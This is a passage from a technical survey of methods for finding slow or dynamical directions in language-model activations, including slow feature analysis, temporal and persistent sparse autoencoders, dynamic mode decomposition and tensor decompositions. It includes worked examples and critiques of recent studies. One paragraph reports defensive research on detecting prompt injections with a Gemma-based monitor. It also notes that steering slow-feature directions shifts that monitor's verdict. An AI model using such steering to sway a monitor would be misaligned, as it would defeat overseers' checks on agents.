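C = AAᵀ and C₁ = ARAᵀ,

where R is a diagonal matrix of the sources' autocorrelations. After whitening, KA is a rotation, and the lagged covariance becomes (KA)R(KA)ᵀ. The eigenvectors of this matrix are the columns of KA, which is the rotation that the ordinary covariance could not determine. From there one can read off all the sources, the fast ones included.

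This approach is called second-order source separation because it uses only products of two values, whereas kurtosis uses fourth powers. It can separate any number of Gaussian sources, whereas ICA can't separate even two, but it requires each source to have a different autocorrelation. Using several lags at once relaxes this requirement, because two sources with the same autocorrelation at lag one may differ at lag ten.

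Slowness is also only one kind of predictability. SFA averages C₁ with its transpose, so it ignores any difference between them, which arises when a process looks different in reverse. For example, if a vector rotates by 90 degrees at every token, its next value is perfectly predictable, but its autocorrelation is zero in every direction, so SFA can't distinguish it from noise. Dynamic mode decomposition, covered in the next section, keeps the information that SFA loses by averaging.

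*Unsupervised Discovery of Temporal Structure in Noisy Data with Dynamical Components Analysis* (2019) proposes another alternative, DCA, which maximises the information that past values provide about future ones. For a single direction and a lag of one, DCA finds the same direction as SFA if the data are Gaussian and the autocorrelations are positive. With several directions, the two methods can differ if the process looks different in reverse. DCA can also capture longer dependencies when it uses longer windows. In one test, a chaotic system with three variables was embedded in 30 noisy dimensions. PCA mostly returned noise unless the system's variance was well above the noise, while DCA recovered the system from much weaker signals.

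### Timescales in Gemma 2

Language models have slow directions, according to a preliminary experiment that one researcher wrote up informally in 2026. The experiment covered only layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and used 5,000 web documents of 1,024 tokens each. The researcher used 4,000 documents to find the directions with a TICA-style method that combined several lags, and the other 1,000 to measure them.

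The timescale of a direction is the number of tokens after which its average autocorrelation within documents drops below a fixed threshold. The 90th percentile timescale was 17 tokens among 256 time-lagged directions, compared with 1 token among 256 principal components and 512 random directions. Shuffling the tokens within each document lowered the time-lagged figure to 1, so the persistence of these directions depends on the order of the text.

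About 31 directions account for 80 per cent of the effect. To measure this, the researcher subtracted the median timescale of random directions from each direction's timescale and added up the excess. The 31 directions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so they are not copies of a smaller set. To check whether other directions in their span are also slow, the researcher drew random directions from that span and from several others.

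| Random directions drawn from | Median timescale (tokens) |
|---|---|
| The slowest direction alone | 492 |
| The span of the slowest 5 | 116 |
| The span of the slowest 13 | 30 |
| The span of all 31 | 25 |
| The first 31 principal components | 1.5 |
| The whole activation space | 1 |

Persistence is therefore concentrated even within the slow span, mainly in about five directions. A direction that encodes only the token's position in the document would also have a long timescale. Subtracting the average activation at each position before the analysis would show how many of the 31 directions encode only position.

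The slow span overlaps little with the leading principal components. The first 31 components contain 9 per cent of its squared length and the first 256 contain 52 per cent, compared with about 1 and 11 per cent for a random subspace. Yet projecting out the top principal components destroyed the persistence of separately fitted slow directions as completely as projecting out the same number of slow directions. Removing 256 random directions had almost no effect.

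The researcher attributes slowness to how the components vary together across lags. This is plausible for whitened components. If a slow variable is spread evenly over 100 of them, it accounts for only 1 per cent of the variance of each, so each looks fast. A weighted sum can still reproduce the variable exactly, because everything else cancels.

The small overlap may also result from comparing read vectors, which have to give large weights to components with little variance. If a variable depends equally on a component with variance 100 and another with variance 1, then 99 per cent of the read vector's squared length lies along the lower-variance component, even though removing either component would damage the reading equally. The write directions would lie much closer to the leading principal components and would better show where the model puts slow information.

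The slow directions mostly follow the style and source of a web page, including its register, formatting, legal boilerplate and leftovers from scraping. A typical direction in the slow span stayed high for at least eight tokens in a row in 126 of 500 documents, compared with 18 for a typical direction in the span of the first 31 principal components. However, the description of what the slow directions follow is based on ten sampled directions per group and rough summaries of the texts with the highest and lowest values.

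The researcher distinguishes state that stays steady throughout a passage from a live variable, such as a running count or an intermediate conclusion, which changes but can still be read from the same direction. The web documents showed mainly the first kind. Testing for live variables would require texts with a known changing quantity, such as proofs or long programs. The experiment also did not test whether changing the slow directions affects the model's output.

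### Temporal Feature Analysis

Sparse autoencoders have a similar blind spot to PCA and ICA. Their training loss is a sum over separate tokens, so the order of the tokens doesn't affect it. Lubana and colleagues put this in Bayesian terms: the loss implies a prior belief that features at different tokens are independent. Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts,

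x_t ≈ D(p_t + n_t),

where D is a learned dictionary of directions. An attention layer computes the predictable code p_t as a weighted average of codes for earlier tokens, and the current activation sets the weights. An ordinary sparse autoencoder then produces the novel code n_t from whatever remains. Only the novel code has to be sparse.

Lubana and colleagues trained the model on a billion activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. On web text, the model explained 79 per cent of the variance, as much as the best ordinary autoencoder. The predictable part made up about 80 per cent of the reconstruction's length but explained only 17 per cent of the variance on its own. This would make sense if the predictable part includes much of the average activation, which adds length without explaining any variance.

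Lubana and colleagues split the activations by frequency along the text into a slow half and a fast half with equal energy. They then compared the codes with each half using CKA, a similarity measure that is 1 when two representations have the same pattern of similarities between tokens.

| Code | Similarity to slow half | Similarity to fast half |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable code | 0.75 | 0.18 |
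| Novel code | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary autoencoders | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |

The first row results partly from the design, since an average over earlier tokens tends to vary slowly. The last row is more informative because it suggests that ordinary autoencoders, which nobody designed to be fast or slow, represent slow information less faithfully.

The predictable code also followed the structure of texts. In 50 stories that GPT-5 wrote with clear event boundaries, tokens from the same event had much more similar predictable codes than tokens from different events. The novel codes and ordinary autoencoder codes showed little similarity even within events. In a separate analysis, the autoencoder codes tended to group tokens by word, with all instances of "and" together. In chat transcripts, only the predictable code clearly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's. That test used the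 chat version of Gemma, although the codes were learned on the base version.

A test on misleading sentences is harder to interpret. In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb, but readers tend to take "the old man" as a phrase. Lubana and colleagues compared the codes of the subject, verb and object in 50 such sentences and 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". The pattern of similarities in the predictable code was almost the same in both sets, while the other codes varied. They take this as a sign that the predictable code reflects the correct reading. But a slowly changing code could also give stable similarities across a five-word sentence without representing its grammar.

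In one experiment, Lubana and colleagues edited Gemma's representations to change its output. They gave the model a long random walk over a small graph whose nodes were everyday words, from which it can learn which words are neighbours. They then replaced the last token's representation with that of another node. When they did this with the predictable code, the next-word predictions shifted to the new node's neighbours for four of the nine nodes. None of the other codes allowed such edits. This limited success is evidence that the model uses some of the slowly varying information.

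Training can also go wrong because the two codes compete to account for the same activation. In Llama models, the novel code often dominated and left the predictable code useless until Lubana and colleagues changed how they enforced sparsity. In a late layer of Llama, the predictable code never became dominant. Lubana et al. suggest that late layers discard context the model no longer needs for its next prediction.

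Lubana and colleagues call their method a Temporal SAE in the conference version of their paper. Bhalla and colleagues use the same name for a different method, which trains a fixed group of its features to have similar values at nearby tokens. This is closer to the idea behind SFA.

### Persistent sparse autoencoders

Both of these methods decide in advance which part of the code should be slow. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* describes a method that learns a separate timescale for each feature instead. An encoder first produces an ordinary sparse activation a_j for feature j. The method then updates a running state,

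h_j(t) = λ_j h_j(t − 1) + (1 − λ_j) a_j(t),

and reconstructs the activation from the states. With λ_j near 0, the feature reflects only the current token. With λ_j near 1, it averages over many tokens. Training adjusts λ_j along with everything else, and a high value survives only if carrying the feature forward improves the reconstruction.

The persistent version reconstructed about as well as ordinary autoencoders, with both explaining 73 per cent of the variance in Gemma 2 2B. But its states have hundreds of non-zero entries per token, against about 20 for the baselines. When the researchers allowed every method only its 20 largest entries, the persistent version explained 69 per cent of the variance and the best baseline 72 per cent.

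Most features were fast. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, the median λ was about 0.13, and 95 per cent of features had values below about 0.45. The median rose with model size, to 0.34 in Pythia-12B. Fast features often matched fixed strings, such as "U.S. Pat. No." or the opening of a database command, while slow ones followed subjects such as cosmology or ethnic discrimination. Fast features were easier for an automatic pipeline to explain from single tokens, as one would expect if slow features respond weakly across a whole passage.

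Even the slow features decay fairly quickly without new input. Gemma's cosmology feature has λ = 0.918, so its state halves in about eight tokens. Its state can last through a long passage only because the text keeps activating the feature.

Slow feature analysis did well on an unusually direct test of ranked recovery. The researchers joined segments of exam questions on different subjects and trained a linear probe to predict the subject at each token from a fraction of the features. Choosing the features with the highest λ worked nearly as well as choosing them with subject labels, and much better than choosing them at random or starting from the fastest. In this test, the λ ranking put the task-relevant features near the top without using labels. However, the task suited the method because the subject stayed the same throughout each segment.

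Much of the benefit seems to come from averaging over time. In one sequence covering four subjects, the mean similarity between the slow features' states was 0.57 higher within a subject than across subjects. For the same features' token-by-token activations, the difference was only 0.03. Averaging a noisy topic detector's output over a passage makes it more accurate, but SFA alone doesn't do this, because each of its outputs depends on one token's activation.

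The researchers also studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads. They ran records of an agent's work through Gemma 2 2B, which served as a monitor, and trained a probe to detect an injection at the end of the untrusted text. Fast features and ordinary autoencoders detected it best at that point, but their accuracy fell towards chance later in the record. Slow features kept a clearer signal up to 350 tokens later.

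Adding a direction built from the slow features also made the monitor more likely to answer that an injection had occurred, and subtracting it made that answer less likely. Directions from the ordinary autoencoders had small or reversed effects. Building these directions required labels, since the probe's weights determined which features went into them. The intervention changed the monitor's judgement rather than the behaviour of the agent under attack.

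Results differ on how well Temporal Feature Analysis performs. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* reports that it explained only 62 per cent of the variance in Gemma, well below the ordinary autoencoders, while Lubana and colleagues found no gap between the two methods. The lower figure comes from a model trained on about half as many tokens. Temporal Feature Analysis may need more training because its attention layer has about a billion parameters at that dictionary size, whereas the persistent autoencoder adds one number per feature.

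### Which task variables are slow

For a variable that is either on or off, the slowness value follows from how long it stays on. Suppose it is on for a fraction p of tokens, in runs with an average length of L. Then its lag-one autocorrelation is

ρ = 1 − 1/(L(1 − p)),

however much the lengths of the runs vary. The table applies this to some made-up but plausible cases.

| Variable | Share of tokens | Average run | Autocorrelation | Slowness value |
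|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text is computer code | 5% | 50 tokens | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Text is inside a quotation | 50% | 20 tokens | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Two-token name | 0.1% | 2 tokens | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The word "not" | 1% | 1 token | −0.01 | 2.02 |

Topic, language, writing style and a chatbot's persona usually last for many tokens, so they are good candidates for SFA. But a variable that never changes within a document has a slowness value of exactly zero, so if language, topic and source all stay constant, they tie. This is the failure from the running example, in which both features had the same autocorrelation. SFA can then recover the span of the document-level variables but not their separate directions. Running ICA within that span might separate them, provided that at most one is Gaussian.

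At the other extreme, a feature that marks a single word has about the same slowness value as noise, so SFA is unlikely to rank it highly. This affects many of the tasks in the earlier sections, because variables such as the letter of the correct answer or the carried one in an addition may be readable at only one or two token positions. SFA also can't run on a dataset with one activation per prompt, because there are no neighbouring tokens to compare.

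A single decisive token can still have lasting effects. After the word "not", the model might represent the rest of the sentence as negated, which would be a slow variable, at least for the length of the sentence. The injection experiment found a lasting trace of this kind. But a transformer doesn't have to keep information in every later activation. An attention block can retrieve it later from the earlier token, so the activations in between may contain no trace of it.

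## Dynamic mode decomposition, which finds directions that follow a linear rule over time

Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) fits one matrix to predict each activation from the one before, then computes the matrix's eigenvalues and eigenvectors, which are called modes. Each mode is a pattern that grows, decays or oscillates at a fixed rate. Unlike slow feature analysis, DMD can also find rotations, because it uses the lagged covariance without averaging it with its transpose. The method first appeared in 2008 in fluid mechanics, where researchers have applied it to jets, detonation waves and the air around high-speed trains.

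### Fitting the linear rule

Tu, Rowley and colleagues (2013), in *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, introduced the version known as exact DMD. It starts from pairs of activations x_t and x_{t+1}. Put the first member of each pair in a column of a matrix X and the second in the same column of Y. DMD looks for the matrix A that minimises

sum of ‖x_{t+1} − Ax_t‖² over all pairs.

The solution is A = YX⁺, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, which substitutes for the inverse and exists for every matrix. If the data are centred and there are enough samples to make C invertible, A equals C₁ᵀC⁻¹, so DMD needs only the two matrices that slow feature analysis uses.

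The order of the pairs doesn't matter, so they can come from many documents. Pooling pairs also reduces noise. When Tu and colleagues combined five runs of an experiment on a turbulent wake, the frequency peaks became sharper, and a fourth peak appeared that wasn't visible in a single run.

A mode is a vector φ that satisfies Aφ = λφ. Suppose an activation is a weighted sum of modes with amplitudes b_j. Then t steps later the fitted rule predicts

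x_t = Σ b_j λ_jᵗ φ_j.

φ_j is a write direction because the amplitude b_j multiplies it. The matching read vector is the left eigenvector ℓ, which satisfies ℓᵀA = λℓᵀ. With several documents, each mode has one vector and one time course shared by all of them, and a separate starting amplitude for each document. *On Koopman Mode Decomposition and Tensor Component Analysis* (Redman, 2021) shows that under certain conditions a tensor method covered in the next section gives the same decomposition.

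The eigenvalue determines how the mode changes over time. Its magnitude gives the growth or decay per step, and its angle in the complex plane gives the rotation per step.

| Eigenvalue | Behaviour of the mode |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | Halves in about 7 steps |
| 1 | Stays constant |
| 1.02 | Doubles in 35 steps |
| −0.9 | Flips its sign at every step while decaying |
| Magnitude 0.95, angle ±36° | Completes a turn in 10 steps, halves in about 14 |

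When the data are real, complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs, and so do their modes. The real and imaginary parts of such a mode span a plane in which the activation rotates. Multiplying the mode by a complex number of magnitude one changes both parts but leaves the plane and the eigenvalue unchanged. DMD can therefore identify the plane of an oscillation but not a particular direction within it.

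For d = 4,096 the matrix A has almost 17 million entries, so software works with a smaller one:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition X = USVᵀ and keep the r largest singular values. If the data are centred, the columns of U are the first r principal components.
2. Form the reduced operator Ã = UᵀYVS⁻¹, which has r rows and r columns.
3. Find its eigenvalues λ and eigenvectors g.
4. Convert each g into a mode, φ = YVS⁻¹g/λ.

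Without truncation, these are exactly the eigenvectors of A with non-zero eigenvalues. The older version of the algorithm uses Ug in step 4 instead, which confines the modes to the span of the principal components kept in step 1.

### Solving the running example

In the running example the lagged covariance is C₁ = 0.9 · a₁a₁ᵀ. Multiplying it by C⁻¹ gives

A = [[0.9, −0.52], [0, 0]],

where each inner bracket is a row. Since (0.9, −0.52) is 0.9 times the read vector w, this matrix reads the current value of z₁, multiplies it by 0.9 and writes the result along a₁. It predicts nothing for the nuisance.

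| | Task variable z₁ | Nuisance z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 0.9 | 0 |
| Mode (write direction) | 0° | 60° |
| Left eigenvector (read direction) | −30° | 90° |

The eigenvectors of DMD's linear rule match both write directions exactly, even though the directions are not perpendicular and the rule predicts the next activation poorly. The predicted part, 0.9z₁a₁, has a variance of 0.81, which is only 8 per cent of the total variance of 10.

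The left eigenvectors satisfy C₁ℓ = λCℓ, which is the slow feature problem without the averaging. If C₁ is symmetric, as it is here, the two methods give the same information. Slow feature analysis returns the read vectors, and multiplying them by C gives the write directions that DMD returns. The methods differ when C₁ isn't symmetric. For the vector from the previous section that rotates by 90 degrees at every token, DMD fits the matrix [[0, −1], [1, 0]]. Its eigenvalues, i and −i, have magnitude one and correspond to a period of four tokens.

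DMD fails in some of the same cases as slow feature analysis. If both features have an autocorrelation of 0.9, A is 0.9 times the identity matrix, so every direction is a mode. If the nuisance partly depends on the task variable, as in the variant from the section on ICA, the mode for z₁ again lies at 30° instead of 0°.

DMD modes have no standard order, and how we sort them determines whether the task variable comes first. Sorting by the magnitude of the eigenvalue puts z₁ first. Sorting by amplitude in the first activation puts the nuisance first in about three quarters of documents, because |z₂| exceeds 1 that often. Sorting by the predicted amplitudes averaged over 20 tokens nearly always puts z₁ first, because the predicted nuisance vanishes after one step. Sorting by each mode's total contribution to the observed activations puts the nuisance first again. The two language-model studies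 below use the last three orders.

### The Koopman operator and delay embedding

A transformer is not linear, so it may seem odd to describe it by one matrix. The usual justification comes from the Koopman operator, which acts on functions of the state instead of on the state itself. If the system moves from x to F(x), the operator K turns a function g into

(Kg)(x) = g(F(x)),

which is the value that g will have one step later. This is linear in g even if F is not, because the next value of a sum of two functions is the sum of their next values. The cost is that the space of functions has infinitely many dimensions.

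Sometimes a few functions are enough. Suppose u becomes 0.9u at each step and v becomes 0.5v + u². No matrix acting on (u, v) can reproduce this, but u² becomes 0.81u², so the three functions u, v and u² follow an exact linear rule. DMD on activations uses only the coordinates, and nobody knows which further functions would complete the set for a language model. This is called the closure problem, and *The Multiverse of Dynamic Mode Decomposition Algorithms* (2023), a review, describes it and noise as the method's two fundamental challenges. According to *ReLaX* (2025), a study of reasoning models, DMD can also return spurious eigenvalues for complex systems.

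Delay embedding adds earlier states to the current one. Tu and colleagues show why this can help, using a standing wave, in which a fixed vector is multiplied by cos(kθ) at step k. Take θ = 45°, a period of eight steps. Since all the data lie along one direction, DMD returns one real eigenvalue, about cos θ = 0.71 over many periods, and a steady oscillation looks like rapid decay. The current value is ambiguous because the wave passes through it once on the way up and once on the way down. The last two values settle the matter through the identity

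cos((k + 1)θ) = 2cos θ · cos(kθ) − cos((k − 1)θ).

If we stack each value on top of the previous one and run DMD on the longer vectors, we get the correct eigenvalues, which have magnitude one and angles of ±45°. Stacking h activations multiplies the number of dimensions by h, so DMD needs more data.

DMD also assumes that the same rule applies at every step. *Modal Analysis of Fluid Flows* (2017) advises using it only for systems without external inputs or a changing rule, unless the DMD model explicitly accounts for them. Language models don't meet this condition whether the time steps are tokens or layers, since every token is a new input and every layer has different weights.

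The method can still give useful averages under these conditions. Tu and colleagues simulated a single number that halves at each step and then receives a large random shock, and DMD estimated the factor as 0.55 instead of 0.5. Along the token axis, the words act as the shocks. The eigenvalues then measure how long information typically persists in the activations, which depends on the text as well as the model. According to the overview of fluid flows, DMD usually works badly for intermittent signals, and features that respond to single words are highly intermittent.

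### Noise and rank

Measurement noise makes features look less persistent than they are. Suppose we add independent noise of variance one to both coordinates in the running example. The noise raises the covariance C but does not change the lagged covariance, so the eigenvalue for z₁ falls from 0.9 to 0.39, and its estimated half-life drops from about seven tokens to less than one. More data would not correct this bias. One remedy is to divide the lag-two covariance of z₁ by its lag-one covariance, which still gives 0.9 because the noise affects neither.

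The directions change less in this case. The mode for z₁ stays at 0°, the nuisance mode moves from 60° to 63°, and the read vector for z₁ moves from −30° to −27°. But the running example is unusually favourable because its modes lie 60 degrees apart and have very different eigenvalues. *Challenges in Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2021) tested systems known to have an exact linear description. Mild noise or mild nonlinearity caused large errors in the eigenvalues, and estimates became very sensitive to noise when the modes were nearly parallel. The 2023 review reports that with noisy data, DMD often can't reproduce even the series used to fit it.

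Noise also produces modes, so the researcher has to decide which ones to keep. *Characterizing and correcting for the effect of sensor noise* (2015) warns that modes that describe the system can't be cleanly separated from modes that are mostly noise. One common approach is to keep only the leading principal components before fitting, as in step 1 of the algorithm, but DMD then favors high-variance directions, as PCA does.

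In the running example, the first principal component, at 57.1°, has 93 per cent of the variance. A rule that keeps 95 per cent of the variance would retain both components, but one that keeps 90 per cent would retain only the first, and DMD would return a single eigenvalue of 0.03. Most researchers would dismiss such a mode as noise. In the older version of the algorithm, the mode is the principal component at 57.1°. The exact version computes the mode from the next activations. The component predicts only z₁ in those activations, so with unlimited data the mode still points along a₁. With a thousand tokens, sampling noise would turn it by about 25°.

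### Short sequences always fit

With fewer pairs than dimensions, DMD can fit almost anything. If the columns of X are linearly independent, then X⁺X is the identity matrix, and

AX = YX⁺X = Y.

The fit is perfect whatever Y contains. Tu and colleagues prove the general condition for a perfect fit, which they call linear consistency. Whenever a weighted sum of the first activations is zero, the same weights must also give zero for the second activations. A sequence of 50 tokens in 4,096 dimensions will normally satisfy this condition because its first activations are linearly independent. When the condition holds and the eigenvalues are distinct, a theorem in *Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2019) guarantees that the modes reconstruct the data. *Clarifying the effect of mean subtraction on Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2021) cautions that a perfect fit may not generalise when there are few snapshots.

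The eigenvalues from such a fit can look meaningful too. For a sequence with m pairs, they are the solutions of

λᵐ = c₀ + c₁λ + … + c_{m−1}λ^{m−1},

where the numbers c_k are the weights that best approximate the last activation as a sum of the earlier ones. Now let the activations be 51 vectors of pure noise in 4,096 dimensions. They are almost perpendicular, so each weight has a size of only about 1/64. But the product of all 50 eigenvalues has the magnitude of c₀, so their typical magnitude is the fiftieth root of 1/64, or 0.92. A plot of these eigenvalues would suggest dozens of slowly decaying oscillations in data where nothing persists from one step to the next.

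If a researcher pools enough documents to have more pairs than dimensions, a perfect fit is no longer guaranteed. The researcher can also reduce the rank or measure the prediction error on held-out documents. Shuffling the tokens before fitting would show which eigenvalues appear without temporal structure.

### Brain recordings

Brunton, Johnson and colleagues (2014), in *Extracting spatial-temporal coherent patterns in large-scale neural recordings using dynamic mode decomposition*, brought the method to neuroscience, using recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain in two patients with epilepsy. They describe DMD as a combination of PCA across electrodes and frequency analysis over time. Each point in a DMD spectrum corresponds to a pattern across all the electrodes, whereas an ordinary frequency spectrum describes one electrode at a time.

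These data have tens of electrodes and hundreds of samples per second, so they have many more time points than channels, unlike a short text in a language model. DMD can return at most as many modes as there are electrodes, which is too few for a signal with many frequencies. Brunton and colleagues therefore used delay embedding, stacking enough time-shifted copies of the data to make the number of rows more than twice the number of samples. With that many rows, DMD can again fit the data perfectly, so a small reconstruction error would prove little. They also truncated the decomposition, and they note that the truncated modes are not a subset of the full ones and can differ greatly from them.

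Brunton and colleagues first tested the method on movements whose effects on brain activity were already known. One patient moved her tongue or the hand on the opposite side of her body from the electrodes when instructed, with 20 trials of each. During movement, modes between 8 and 32 cycles per second weakened across the sensorimotor cortex, the region that controls movement and processes touch. Modes between 76 and 100 cycles per second strengthened in small areas that differed for tongue and hand. Both results agreed with earlier maps from a large group of patients. The algorithm did not use the movement labels, but they needed the labels afterwards to average the modes and compare them with rest.

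They then looked for sleep spindles, which are brief bursts of activity at about 12 to 15 cycles per second during sleep. They applied DMD to overlapping 0.3-second windows and kept modes whose power near these frequencies was unusually high in three consecutive windows. Clustering these modes gave four or five groups of electrodes per patient, some local and others spread across distant sites. There was no independent map of these networks to check the groups against.

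In both analyses, decades of earlier research had established which frequencies mattered, so researchers could use them to choose among the modes. Researchers who study language models have no comparable list of frequencies.

### Finding influential words with DMDIntel

Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, applied DMD along the token axis to find which words led a model to its classification. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Mistral 7B to classify product reviews as positive or negative, posts as hateful or not, and news posts as fake or not. They took the output of one MLP block at every token and subtracted the vector that the prompt template produces without any text. They fitted DMD to the results separately for each text and kept the five modes with the largest amplitudes.

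A word's score is the change in the activation when the model reads it, projected onto each of the five modes, with the absolute values added up:

s_t = Σ |φ_j · (h_t − h_{t−1})|, for modes of length one.

This uses the modes as read vectors although they are write directions, so other features can leak into the score. The left eigenvectors would have been the natural choice.

Joshi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rank up to 20 important words in each text as a reference. Two human annotators also ranked words in 100 texts per dataset, and GPT-4.1 agreed with them almost as well as they agreed with each other. The main measure was recall, the share of the reference words that appear in a method's top 20 words for reviews or top 10 for the other texts. The baselines were PCA with the same scoring formula and two standard attribution methods, integrated gradients and SHAP.

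DMDIntel's recall is 0.06 to 0.28 higher than that of SHAP. Against PCA, it gains 0.02 to 0.07 in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and text type, ties in one and loses in one. The abstract's claim that DMDIntel wins "by far" therefore fits the comparison with SHAP better than the one with PCA. Joshi and colleagues also tried four versions of their method and put the best one for each dataset in the main tables. The versions differ by at most 0.03. On fake news all four beat PCA, but on negative reviews with Qwen three of the four fall slightly below it.

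In a second test, they replaced the words that each method ranked highest with blanks and measured how far the classifier's accuracy fell. The table gives averages over the three models, with the drops in percentage points.

| Texts | Recall, PCA | Recall, DMDIntel | Accuracy drop, PCA | Accuracy drop, DMDIntel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 0.67 | 0.68 | 15.4 | 13.7 |
| Positive reviews | 0.72 | 0.76 | 21.7 | 22.1 |
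| Hateful posts | 0.62 | 0.64 | 51.9 | 44.8 |
| Fake news | 0.70 | 0.75 | not reported | not reported |

PCA caused the larger drop in seven of the nine individual comparisons, so the words it picked generally mattered more to the classifiers. Joshi and colleagues write that their method consistently came first or second in this test, but it ranked last among the three methods in four of the nine cases. I would give the masking test more weight than recall, because GPT-4.1's rankings reflect which words a reader would consider important, and a classifier may rely on others.

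Recall is also hard to interpret without a random baseline. Twenty words chosen at random from a 40-word text would include half of the reference words on average, and a third of the reviews had between 15 and 40 tokens.

Part of DMDIntel's advantage depends on subtracting the template vector. Without this step, its recall on reviews fell to about PCA's level. PCA would lose little from leaving the step out, because it normally subtracts the mean.

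Joshi and colleagues fitted a separate linear rule to each text, using at most 100 tokens in a space of thousands of dimensions, and measured the error on those same tokens. As the previous calculation shows, even noise would allow a nearly perfect fit under these conditions. Their reconstruction errors of 6 to 13 per cent are therefore weak evidence for their conclusion that a linear rule approximates the model quite accurately. They also found that the modes were decaying or stable in every text, but noise would produce this too.

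### Topic fingerprints across layers

Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, applied the method across layers and avoided the problem of short sequences. They took 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and recorded the hidden states at every layer. In their main model, Qwen2.5 3B, the 36 layers give 3,600 pairs per subject, in a space of 2,048 dimensions. They reduced the rank to 100 and fitted one matrix per subject to all its questions and layers.

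Given the true state at one layer, the matrix predicted the state at the next with an average error of 0.184, as a fraction of the state's length. A low error is partly to be expected, because neighbouring states in the residual stream are already similar. In Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts found that the cosine between successive states rises with depth. Kayal and Dashti therefore also measured the error of predicting no change. On the five subjects for which they did so, this error was 0.245, and DMD's was about 22 per cent lower, at 0.190. Kernel DMD, a nonlinear version, did far worse than either, with an error of at least 0.64.

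The fit was much better in the middle of the network than at the ends. It explained about 99 per cent of the variance between layers 3 and 33, but none at the first step, about half at the third and 73 per cent at the last. Kayal and Dashti conclude that the middle of the network is nearly linear. However, they calculate explained variance as one minus the squared error, which makes high scores easy to reach. Predicting no change gives an average error of 0.245, and that error at every layer would score 94 per cent. Massive activations could also produce a similar profile if the recorded states include them, because they change mainly near the two ends.

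Kayal and Dashti called the subspace spanned by the 50 modes that contribute most to a subject's hidden states its fingerprint, and compared fingerprints by their principal angles. Their main result is that for 72 per cent of subjects, the nearest other fingerprint came from the same broad category, such as the humanities, compared with 24 per cent by chance. The fingerprints were also reproducible. When Kayal and Dashti split each subject's questions into two halves and computed a fingerprint from each, 97 per cent of the first-half fingerprints were closest to the second-half fingerprint of the same subject, compared with 2 per cent by chance. Six other Qwen and Llama models gave similar results.

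Less obviously, econometrics, computer security and college computer science all had machine learning among their three nearest subjects. Kayal and Dashti suggest that the model may apply a shared quantitative computation to them. Shared vocabulary or question format could also place them close together.

Kayal and Dashti acknowledge that they did not test whether each subject's mean hidden state or a plain PCA subspace would group the subjects equally well. This comparison is crucial, and their results for different numbers of modes suggest that PCA would come close.

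| Modes in the fingerprint | Nearest subject in same category | At least one of three nearest subjects matches by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 19% |
| 10 | 65% | 61% |
| 50 | 72% | 75% |
| 100 | 72% | 74% |
| Chance | 24% | 16% |

For the last column, they compared the three nearest fingerprints with the three nearest subjects according to a separate model that embeds the subjects' names. When all 100 modes are used, their choice and order don't matter, and the fingerprint is the 100-dimensional principal subspace (without centring) after one application of the layer-to-layer map. That map changes the states only a little, so this fingerprint should be close to the principal subspace itself. It still does as well as the fingerprint made from 50 selected modes, so the dynamics may contribute little to the grouping.

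The table also shows that a single mode carries little information about the topic. Whatever the fingerprints capture is spread over many directions, so a researcher looking for one direction per topic would not find it here.

Neither study tests whether DMD recovers a direction that the model is known to use. Joshi and colleagues intervened on words, and Kayal and Dashti did not intervene. The interchange interventions in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark could test this for modes fitted on a general corpus, using the same kind of mask that selected among the principal components.

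## Tensor methods, which use several axes of the data at once

A researcher who runs the same text through a model twice, once alone and once after an instruction, gets two activations for every token. Tensor methods use the fact that these activations come in matching pairs. The methods in the earlier sections can process both sets, but they don't use the pairing. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of axes, so a vector has one axis and a matrix has two. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) reports that tensor decompositions developed separately in psychology and quantum physics. In language models, engineers mostly use them to save memory and computation.

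### Unfolding the array

Let T_{itk} be the value of coordinate i at token t in condition k. With d dimensions, n tokens and K conditions, T is a d × n × K array. Fixing the condition gives a slice X_k, an ordinary activation matrix with one column per token. Layers or prompts can replace conditions, as in Fernando and Guitchounts's array, whose axes are texts, layers and dimensions.

PCA needs a matrix, so we first have to unfold the array. Unfolding along the dimension axis puts the slices side by side, which gives d rows and nK columns. Unfolding along the condition axis turns each slice into one long row, which gives K rows and dn columns. Both unfoldings keep every number, but PCA gives the same components regardless of column order, so after the first unfolding it ignores which columns belong to the same token.

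To see what this costs, suppose that the instruction makes the model in the running example follow quotations more closely. The same tokens recur in both conditions with the same values of z₁ and z₂, but the contribution of z₁ doubles:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ without the instruction,

x = 2z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ with it.

The variance along a₁ is 1 in one condition and 4 in the other, which averages to 2.5. Unfolding along the dimension axis therefore gives the covariance 2.5 · a₁a₁ᵀ + 9 · a₂a₂ᵀ, whose eigenvectors lie at 52.2° and −37.8°. Neither matches a write direction (0° and 60°) or a read vector (−30° and 90°). Adding the second condition made the result worse, since PCA on the first condition alone gave a component at −32.9°, closer to the read vector for z₁.

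### Higher-order SVD and Tucker decomposition

Higher-order SVD applies PCA along every axis. It unfolds the array along each axis in turn, computes a singular value decomposition of each unfolding (usually without centring), and keeps the leading patterns. This gives a matrix of directions A, a matrix of token patterns B and a matrix of condition patterns C. A small core array G then records how strongly each combination of patterns occurs:

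T_{itk} ≈ Σ G_{pqr} A_{ip} B_{tq} C_{kr}, summed over p, q and r.

Any approximation of this form is a Tucker decomposition. The number of patterns can differ between axes, which is useful if the data contain hundreds of directions but only three distinct ways of responding to the conditions.

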